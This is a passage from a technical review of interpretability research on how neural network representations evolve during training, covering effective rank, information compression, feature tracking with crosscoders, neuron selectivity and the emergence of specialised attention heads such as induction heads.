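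Their mathematical explanation is that each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current size. This cannot be the whole cause, because if every direction grew by the same percentage, their shares of the variance would stay the same. To increase its share, the dominant direction has to grow by a larger percentage than the others. It did so in the simulation, but the theory assumes linear features and inputs that don't interfere with each other, and neither assumption holds for a transformer.

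In the simple model, compression begins because the network has more to represent than it has room for. In the broad-to-narrow pattern, a falling effective rank could therefore mean that the network is using the same directions for several jobs, which is the opposite of specialisation.

### Other models and other starting points

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the same rise and fall in a model of a different design, with 14 layers and 254 million weights, trained on about 100 billion tokens. They saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, so the first may have come too late to catch an initial collapse.

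Their main experiment also tested whether models with a lower rank perform better. Before normal pretraining, they trained one copy of the model on formal logical proofs. This copy ended up with a lower effective rank than one that started from random weights, and averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the other copy. It also lost less accuracy when they deleted 40% of the weights.

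These results fit the idea that compact representations are better, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Cheng and colleagues included only tasks on which at least one of the models with extra preliminary training had reached 80%, which could favour those models. They ran each condition at full length only once. The logic-trained copy was only slightly better at predicting ordinary text (a perplexity of 11.07 compared with 11.18), and a copy first trained on nested brackets also reached 11.07 without the same drop in rank. Training on logic may also have improved the model's skills and lowered its rank separately.

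In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger set of 108 OLMo-style models and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn the final activations into token predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a low rank in these weights was harmful. Models with a higher rank did tend to perform better, but some performed steadily with a very low rank. The rank depended heavily on the batch size and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Effective rank can therefore reflect how a model is trained as well as what it learns. These results are for weights, so they don't contradict the results for activations.

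The size of the initial collapse also depends on where the measurement starts. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, trained a 0.6-billion-weight transformer from random weights to forecast numerical time series, such as demand or temperature. Its average effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. Random weights scatter the inputs in nearly all directions, so most of this fall came from removing noise the network had never used.

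A copy that had already learned language behaved differently. Its effective rank on time series fell from about 50 to about 27. It fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones. On ordinary text, the same model's rank fell from about 165 to about 25 as it lost the ability to predict language. Effective rank therefore describes how a network responds to particular inputs, and a drop in rank may mean that the network is losing an ability.

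Random networks don't always start with too many dimensions, either. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight trained models with 156 untrained ones. It used the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, to measure how many directions the tokens of a single document vary along. (For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, this gives 2.67 instead of 2.83.) Most of the untrained networks with small random weights squeezed the tokens into very few directions, while most of those with large weights spread them over a great many.

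The trained models all ended between these extremes, typically with a little over 100 effective directions out of the 1,536 to 5,120 available. Training would therefore have to raise the number from some starting points and lower it from others. Song and colleagues also tracked Pythia-1.4B through training, and their measure fell early and then recovered, much as effective rank did.

### What post-training does

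Li and colleagues also measured effective rank through the three later stages of training that turned Llama-3.1-8B into an assistant, Tülu 3.1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Effective rank rose steadily in both stages. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example in mathematics. Effective rank fell steadily in this stage.

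The fall coincided with less varied answers. The researchers gave each model many attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the version before that stage when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256.

For example, suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another has a 10% chance of solving either on each attempt. With one attempt at each problem, the first model solves half of them and the second solves a tenth on average. With 50 attempts, the first still solves half, but the second solves over 99% on average. Tülu's later version became more reliable at what it could already do, but lost some of the variety that helps when there are many attempts. This is the closest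 match in these experiments to the popular idea of expertise as efficient but inflexible.

Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorisation of particular instructions, which could make a model less robust on unfamiliar ones. To support this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints. Starting from later checkpoints improved results on text like the fine-tuning examples, but not on a different set of instructions. Since the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, it doesn't show that expansion during fine-tuning caused this difference.

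Fine-tuning may also reduce the number of activations a network needs without reducing the number of dimensions its representation uses. Szatkowski and colleagues found that, among the larger Gemma 3 models, the instruction-tuned versions could do without more of their activations than the pretrained versions, whereas Tülu's representation used more dimensions after the same kind of training. These are different models, so this isn't a direct comparison, but both changes could happen in one network.

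### The dispute over information compression

An older debate asked whether networks discard information as they learn. It began with the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation $Z$ of an input $X$ keeps whatever helps to predict the output $Y$ and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta \, I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. A perfect bottleneck for reading handwritten digits would keep which digit it was and forget the slant of the writing.

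In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks learn in two phases. In the fitting phase, the layers gain information about the output. In the longer compression phase that follows, the layers lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the networks' ability to generalise to new examples to this loss.

Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the compression came from the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which flattens out near -1 and 1, and had estimated information by sorting activations into bins. Suppose two inputs give a neuron totals of 0.3 and 0.5. Tanh turns these into about 0.29 and 0.46, which fall into different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the totals become 3 and 5, and tanh turns them into 0.995 and 0.9999. They now share a bin, so the estimated information drops, although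 the exact activations still differ. ReLU would output 3 and 5, which remain far apart, and Saxe and colleagues found no comparable compression phase in ReLU networks. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), later work by Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily have to compress to generalise.

Conklin and colleagues have now studied this question in large language models. Their method scales each set of activations to the same length, so activations can't appear compressed just because they have grown. It then assigns each set partly to several random reference points, according to how closely their directions match, and calculates how much information the assignments contain about the current and next tokens.

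In OLMo-2 7B and 32B, the representations first gained information about the output. They then lost information about the input, starting around when the loss levelled off, much as the theory predicts. The 1B model completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from optimal compression. Across 47 finished models from six families, the ratio of output information to input information, $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks.

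So the two-phase pattern is not just an artefact of tanh, but not every network shows it. The new estimate still depends on how finely the method distinguishes between activations, and Conklin and colleagues use it to compare models on the same data, not to measure their true information content. They also find that when they include several tokens of context, information about the output falls along with information about the input. This looks less like a model discarding only what it doesn't need, though they point out that in language the same kind of text is both input and output.

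The design of transformers also works against compression. Through residual connections, each layer adds its output to the existing representation instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers can survive. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that these connections tend to inhibit compression and that even late layers retain rich information.

Losing information is also different from losing dimensions, because a network could keep all its information about the input in fewer dimensions, or discard some of that information and still use as many dimensions as before. Li and colleagues found the compression-seeking phase in both small and large models, while Conklin and colleagues found no lasting compression in OLMo-2 1B.

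### Neural collapse

The most extreme narrowing occurs in image classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues long after a network has learned to label every training image correctly, and called it neural collapse. In the last layer before the output, the activations for images of the same class become almost identical, so all the cat images in the training set end up at nearly the same point. The points for different classes move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common centre.

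With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane and so uses two dimensions. In general, $K$ equally common classes use $K - 1$ dimensions with equal variance, so the effective rank is $K - 1$. A ten-class network that had collapsed completely would have an effective rank of nine, however many neurons its last layer had. These nine directions may not line up with individual neurons, so even complete collapse doesn't mean that each class has its own specialist neuron.

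The standard result requires classes with equal numbers of examples, a network that can fit every example, and enough dimensions to place the classes symmetrically. Language models meet none of these conditions in ordinary pretraining, because some tokens are far more common than others, the same words can have many correct continuations, and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

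Song and colleagues made a related comparison, using documents instead of classes. If collapse were complete, all of a document's tokens would have the same representation, so the distance between documents would be infinitely large relative to the variation within each one. In the trained models, the squared distance from a document's average to the average of the other documents was only about equal to their measure of the variation within it. These measurements leave out the final layer, where neural collapse would be strongest, but they show that the earlier layers keep a document's tokens well apart.

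## Do individual features become more specific or more general?

In language models, the features that matter for grammar tend to become more general. Early in training, many of them respond to a single token, such as one word ending. Later ones more often respond to a whole category, such as prepositions, so each has a clearer function but fires for more inputs. However, some units in language models become more selective, meaning they respond to a narrower range of inputs. In image classifiers, selectivity rises sharply and then partly falls.

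### Following one feature through training

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns a layer's activations into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. This works well for a single checkpoint, but according to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), two autoencoders can find different features even when trained on the same activations. If each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, a feature may therefore seem to vanish between checkpoints only because the autoencoder changed.

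A crosscoder learns one list of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the method in three steps:

1. They ran the same text through every checkpoint $\theta$ and recorded one layer's activations, $\mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x)$, for each token $x$.
2. An encoder combined the activations from all checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{f}(x)$.
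3. A separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilt that checkpoint's activations from the shared list.

In symbols,

$$\mathbf{f}(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\theta} W_{enc}^{\theta}\, \mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\theta}(x) = W_{dec}^{\theta}\, \mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}^{\theta}$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero and the $\mathbf{b}$'s are constants. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}^{\theta}$, written $W_{dec,i}^{\theta}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$, so a feature can point in different directions at different times. The crosscoder's own loss is

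$$\sum_{\theta} \lVert \mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\theta}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta} \sum_i \Omega\left(f_i(x)\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\theta} \rVert\right)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty for using features, where $\Omega$ increases with its input and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a feature for French text exists at the end of training but not at step 0. A long direction for it at step 0 would increase both terms of the loss, so minimising the loss shrinks that direction almost to nothing. The direction's length, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to tell from a checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers made smaller errors where the decoder norm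 was higher, with an average correlation of -0.867.

### Old features fade and new ones emerge

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were already present before training, when the networks' weights were random. These features dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. They mostly carried information about individual tokens. Even an untrained transformer can have such features, because each token enters it as a different list of random numbers.

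Other features began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features rotated to a direction almost orthogonal (at right angles) to their old one. After that they rotated more slowly.

Most of the new features were present at over 60% of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, this isn't the same as 60% of training. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 could be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so any that exceeded 60% must have lasted for nearly all of the remaining training.

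To see whether complex features come later, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen new features from 1 to 5. A feature for a single word scores 1, one for words of the same class scores 2, and one that links diverse contexts through a common theme scores 5, so "more complex" largely means "more general". Features that peaked later were somewhat more general on average, but the correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

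The order was clearer for particular types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token emerged between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, when few of the new features exist. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the models were mostly learning how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. The loss approached the lowest value possible from those frequencies alone. They call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

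They also measured how much room the features take up. Each feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction at one checkpoint and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. If there are only two features and they are orthogonal, each has a dimensionality of 1. If they are identical, each has a dimensionality of one half. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This resembles the early collapse and recovery of effective rank.

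Ge and colleagues compare their two phases with the fitting and compression phases of the information bottleneck theory. The comparison is loose, since total dimensionality increased in their second phase. That phase also began while the loss was still falling, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that compression started around when the loss levelled off.

### From word endings to grammatical categories

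In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the features that models use to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the teachers are" instead of "the teachers is". They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints and estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if they set a feature to zero. They then divided each feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all checkpoints in the set, ignoring signs.

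These are some of the results for Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
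| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular tokens generally lost influence, while features for grammatical categories gained it. The "man" feature was an exception, mattering at the beginning and end of training but hardly at all in between. Pythia-1B was already over 90% accurate on the agreement test after 4 billion tokens, so the features it relied on kept changing after its performance had levelled off. OLMo-1B went through a similar change over a longer period.

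In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, some features for a single language were replaced by features that worked across several. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, but was much higher by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation or brackets.

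This evidence has limits. A grammar test is likely to pick out grammatical features, so the results may not apply to features in general. The researchers also labelled the features by hand, which is partly subjective, and estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn.

Whether this counts as narrowing depends on whether selectivity is measured across tokens or grammatical categories. The "-ans" feature responds to far fewer tokens than the preposition feature, which fires for many different words. But the preposition feature is more selective for grammatical category, because a word ending in "-ans" can be a plural noun, as in "two scans", or a singular verb, as in "she scans". The later features have a more specific function but respond to a wider range of inputs.

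### How crosscoders can split and merge features

A crosscoder can also make gradual change look like replacement. Because all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, each feature has essentially one firing pattern throughout training. If a feature gradually responded to fewer inputs, the crosscoder might represent it as several features, each taking over from the last.

In Pythia-160M, for example, Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature of this kind was active at each checkpoint. But the total number of such features over the whole run increased as the researchers enlarged the crosscoder from 6,144 to 98,304 features. The number of features that seem to appear and disappear therefore depends partly on the size of the crosscoder.

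The researchers say that this splitting is rare and mainly affects features that fire often. They suggest that the underlying feature's firing pattern was becoming more specialised. If so, a crosscoder may miss some of the narrowing it could be used to detect.

The opposite error would be to merge unrelated features. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because a merged feature would fire for the wrong inputs and make the reconstructed activations less accurate. This is a good reason to expect few such errors in a large crosscoder, but a weaker one for a small crosscoder, which may not have room to represent every feature separately.

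### A few broad features and many narrow ones

Researchers can train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and then match their features, which allows a feature's firing pattern to change during training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted two features at successive checkpoints as the same if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

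Broad features, whose activity was spread over many tokens, were much more likely to last than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

Narrower features then formed beneath these persistent ones, meaning they fired mostly on tokens that already activated a broader feature. This hierarchy contained 31% of Pythia-160M's active features at step 1,000 and 64% by the end of training. A network can therefore gain specific features without any existing feature becoming narrower. This order is also consistent with evidence that networks learn broad categories before fine ones.

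A feature lower in the hierarchy isn't necessarily a subtype of the one above it, though. One persistent feature responded to words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite". Of the seven broad features that Stecher and colleagues list beneath it, only three were specialisations of it. The other four appeared there because of how their tokens happened to be distributed.

The method also leaves out very specific features. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which would exclude a detector for a rare word. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) uses a lower cut-off of 0.1% of test samples, which would still exclude the rarest features. Cut-offs like these make it hard to know whether highly specific features become more common.

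An ablation experiment on Pythia-160M gives little support to the idea that the model depends on a core of broad concepts. Removing all 51 persistent features raised the model's loss by 0.90. Removing 49 broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow ones made no detectable difference. But almost all the increase from removing the persistent features came from 19 that responded largely to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and web-page separators. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, raised the loss by only 0.001.

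### One neuron from start to finish

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) builds sparsity into the language model itself instead of using autoencoders. All but the last two layers pass on only their 64 largest activations. This makes individual neurons easier to interpret and lets researchers follow the same neuron through training without having to match features between checkpoints.

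Their measure of selectivity is token entropy:

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is token $d$'s share of the neuron's activation over the vocabulary. $H$ is zero if the neuron responds to only one token, and highest if it responds equally to all of them. During training, the lower end of the range of entropies fell, so the most selective neurons became more selective. One neuron came to respond to the word "work". Until about step 1,000 it did so only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all of them. Artificially raising its activation made the model write more about work.

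This is clearer evidence of narrowing in individual units, but only in a model designed to be sparse. Takahashi and colleagues tightened the limit on activations over the first 20% of training, which may have pushed neurons to specialise. The design also reduced performance. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, their largest sparse model scored 32.6%, compared with 64.1% for the equivalent ordinary model, although the researchers describe the sparse design's performance as comparable.

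### Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

Researchers can measure selectivity in image classifiers using the classes the networks learn to recognise. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues tracked the class selectivity index in the image classifier ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell to a lower level in the early and middle layers and settled there, but it stayed high in the last group of layers, which feed the final decision.

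The researchers speculate that the early layers may begin by learning crude shortcuts. At the start of training, early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so an early layer's rough prediction of the class can pass almost unchanged to the output. As the layers come to do different things, the early ones no longer need to identify the class. This explanation fits the measurements.

Selectivity did help at the beginning of training. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised it in the early and middle layers from the start, the network ended up less accurate, but introducing the same penalty after one to five epochs hardly changed accuracy. However, strongly encouraging extra selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network much worse.

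These results seem to conflict with *Selectivity considered harmful*, in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity throughout training, often without reducing accuracy. In one network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing it raised accuracy by over 2%. The strength of the penalty on selectivity probably explains the difference. Ranadive and colleagues also found that a mild penalty had little effect, even when applied from the start of training, and the clearest damage came from penalties 10 to 20 times stronger.

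Leavitt and Morcos also found that even small increases in selectivity significantly reduced accuracy. The low-selectivity networks had not simply moved their class preferences from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

Relying heavily on individual units can be a sign of poor learning. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as units were switched off than networks trained on real labels. Of 200 networks trained on the same images with real labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, dependence on individual units began to increase just as performance on training and test images diverged.

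The most selective units weren't usually the most important ones. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was -0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

However, the index detects only preferences for whole classes. A neuron that responds only to vertical edges would have low class selectivity, because vertical edges appear in pictures of doors, trees and people. Early layers could therefore lose their preference for particular classes while their neurons became more specialised in edges or textures. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's finding that networks generalised better when their neurons were more selective for the orientation of edges, and that removing highly orientation-selective neurons hurt accuracy more than removing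 others.

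## How do attention heads come to do different jobs?

Researchers followed each attention head in a small transformer during training and found that the heads all begin alike and then separate into types. Some memorise common phrases, some match brackets, and some copy from earlier in the text. The broad-to-narrow pattern predicts this division of labour, but this division doesn't require any heads to stop working.

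### Induction heads

The best-understood specialists are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. Each works with a second head to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, A and then B, in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. B's representation now includes the fact that A came before it.
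2. In a later layer, when the model processes the second A, the induction head attends to tokens that came after an A. It finds B and copies it to the output.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because B and the second A initially share no information. The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

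To see how this affects the model, Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, an improvement they call in-context learning. It was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed near that level for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

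Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, causing a bump in the training curve. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice. Models with only one layer showed none of these changes.

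This timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the models' design. They let each head match the current token against a mixture of an earlier token and the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

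This is strong causal evidence for small models. The researchers ran no ablations on their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also point out that models may learn to combine layers in general at this time, which would allow other mechanisms to form alongside induction heads.

### What determines when they form

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how induction heads emerge and how varied they are. Later work has clarified when these heads emerge and what role they play.

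Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of passages per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per passage). They also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. The number of training tokens before induction heads emerged fitted the formula

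$$N = e^{13.26} \, B^{0.63} \, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size means that the heads emerge after about 23% fewer steps, but 55% more tokens, because each step covers twice as many.

Pythia was trained on batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula gives about 820 million tokens, or roughly step 390. But most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B emerged after step 10,000. They measured features in ordinary text, whereas the formula is based on attention measured on random tokens. Even so, the gap suggests that a model may keep developing ways to use repetition long after the basic copying heads exist.

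Induction heads also form only if copying helps the model predict the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. At 10%, they didn't form however often tokens reappeared. They also didn't form in models trained on natural text in passages of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs.

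There is also reason to doubt that induction heads are behind all in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that different heads, called function vector heads, let models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls over a long text, a broader measure that depends heavily on repeated words.

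### Measuring complexity with the local learning coefficient

The test for induction heads only finds heads whose job researchers already know. A more general approach is to measure each head's complexity using the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to perform as well as it does.

Suppose we allow the loss to be slightly above its minimum, by up to $\epsilon$. Some volume of nearby weight settings will meet this limit. If we reduce $\epsilon$, that volume shrinks, approximately as

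$$V(\epsilon) \approx c \, \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an additional logarithmic factor.) Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so a higher coefficient means that good settings become rare more quickly.

For a single weight $w$ with a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable settings run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, a range of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Ten independent weights of this kind give $\lambda = 5$, and weights that have no effect on the loss add nothing. A component with a high coefficient is complex in the sense that its weights have to hold a lot of information.

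Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead use the estimate

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*) \right)$$

Here $w^*$ is the network's current weights, and $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples. A noisy version of gradient descent samples weights near $w^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these samples. $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In the one-weight example, the sampled values of $w^2$ average $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct.

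Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the measure to individual heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined version varies only one head's weights. The data-refined version calculates the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

The theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The estimates also depend on the sampling settings, and researchers can't check them because the true coefficient of a transformer is unknown. Wang and colleagues believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly, but they don't guarantee the values.

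### Five stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues applied the measure to a transformer with about 3 million weights. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient for the whole network levelled off, and then looked for changes in what the model could do:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
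| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and position in the text starts to matter |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that would become the induction circuit had begun to write to and read from shared directions in the second stage, before their attention patterns showed any sign of induction. The sudden change in behaviour therefore built on more gradual changes in these heads.

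The network's estimated complexity also fell in the third stage, though not in every repeat of the experiment. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why, but the fall means that learning something new doesn't always make a network more complex.

For this model, trained on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads will form at about step 1,400, six times too early. The model's small vocabulary and lack of feed-forward layers might explain the error.

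### Sixteen heads diverge

Wang and colleagues then followed each of the 16 heads in the same model. To identify a head's job at the end of training, they ablated it, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for common patterns. Many heads specialised in "multigrams", frequent sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

| Type of head | Number | What it does |
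|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Attends to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | Attends to the current token; its wider role is unclear |
| Induction | 2 | Continues repeated sequences |
| Multigram: matched pairs | 3 | Helps to close brackets, quotations and pairs such as "neither ... nor" |
| Multigram: other phrases | 8 | Predicts common phrases, dates, prices and so on |

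The heads' complexity curves were similar at the start of training and then diverged. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, and an algorithm that grouped the curves by shape largely reproduced the types. The groups also fitted most of the heads in three more models that the researchers trained from different random starting weights. A single run would have been weak evidence, because the researchers chose the number of groups by eye and each layer had only eight curves.

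In the second layer, the heads that had memorised the most multigrams ended up with the highest complexity, and the induction and bracket-matching heads ended up lower. This makes sense because a head has to store information about each phrase it memorises, whereas one copying rule works for any pair of tokens. An induction head therefore specialises in one operation that it can apply to many different tokens, much like the later grammatical features that respond to a whole category of words.

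The two induction heads had almost the same complexity at the end of training. When Wang and colleagues measured complexity on computer code instead, one of them scored significantly higher. Removing that head mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it was partly specialised for code. It also formed several thousand steps later than the other. The same types of head appeared in all four training runs, but two runs produced only one induction head, so the way the model divided the work among its heads varied.

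*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recovered the induction circuit in the same model with a different method, based on how the model's components respond to small changes in the data. This method also picked out the previous-token, current-token and induction heads as a group. That makes the grouping more credible, but the evidence still comes from one very small model.

### Heads change jobs and start to cooperate

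Several heads changed jobs during training. At step 8,500, the two heads that became previous-token heads were still predicting ordinary phrases. A third head in the first layer was completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end of training it helped to match brackets. Another initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", but a second-layer head later took over this job.

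Wang and colleagues think that the first-layer multigram heads stopped handling some simple phrases as they began to support the heads above them. They tested this on a second-layer head that closes brackets. Late in training, cutting off its input from the first-layer multigram heads made it worse at closing nested brackets, where one pair sits inside another, but had little effect on unnested ones. So although the heads had become more specialised, closing nested brackets depended on several of them working together.

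Attention to grammar can also appear abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, suddenly developed attention structured by syntax, the grammatical relations between words. According to Hoogland and colleagues, this coincided with a spike in two measures of complexity. One was Fisher information, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. The other was an estimate of how many dimensions its representations use.

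### Different jobs without fewer active heads

Heads can take on different jobs while just as many of them stay active. Wang and colleagues could link all 16 heads to recognisable kinds of prediction at the end of training, though they didn't measure how strongly each head was active during it. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head has no natural "off" state like a ReLU neuron's, although it may contribute little to the output.

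A head can remain important to the model after its complexity falls. The induction heads were among the simplest in the second layer, but in small models of this kind they account for almost all in-context learning.

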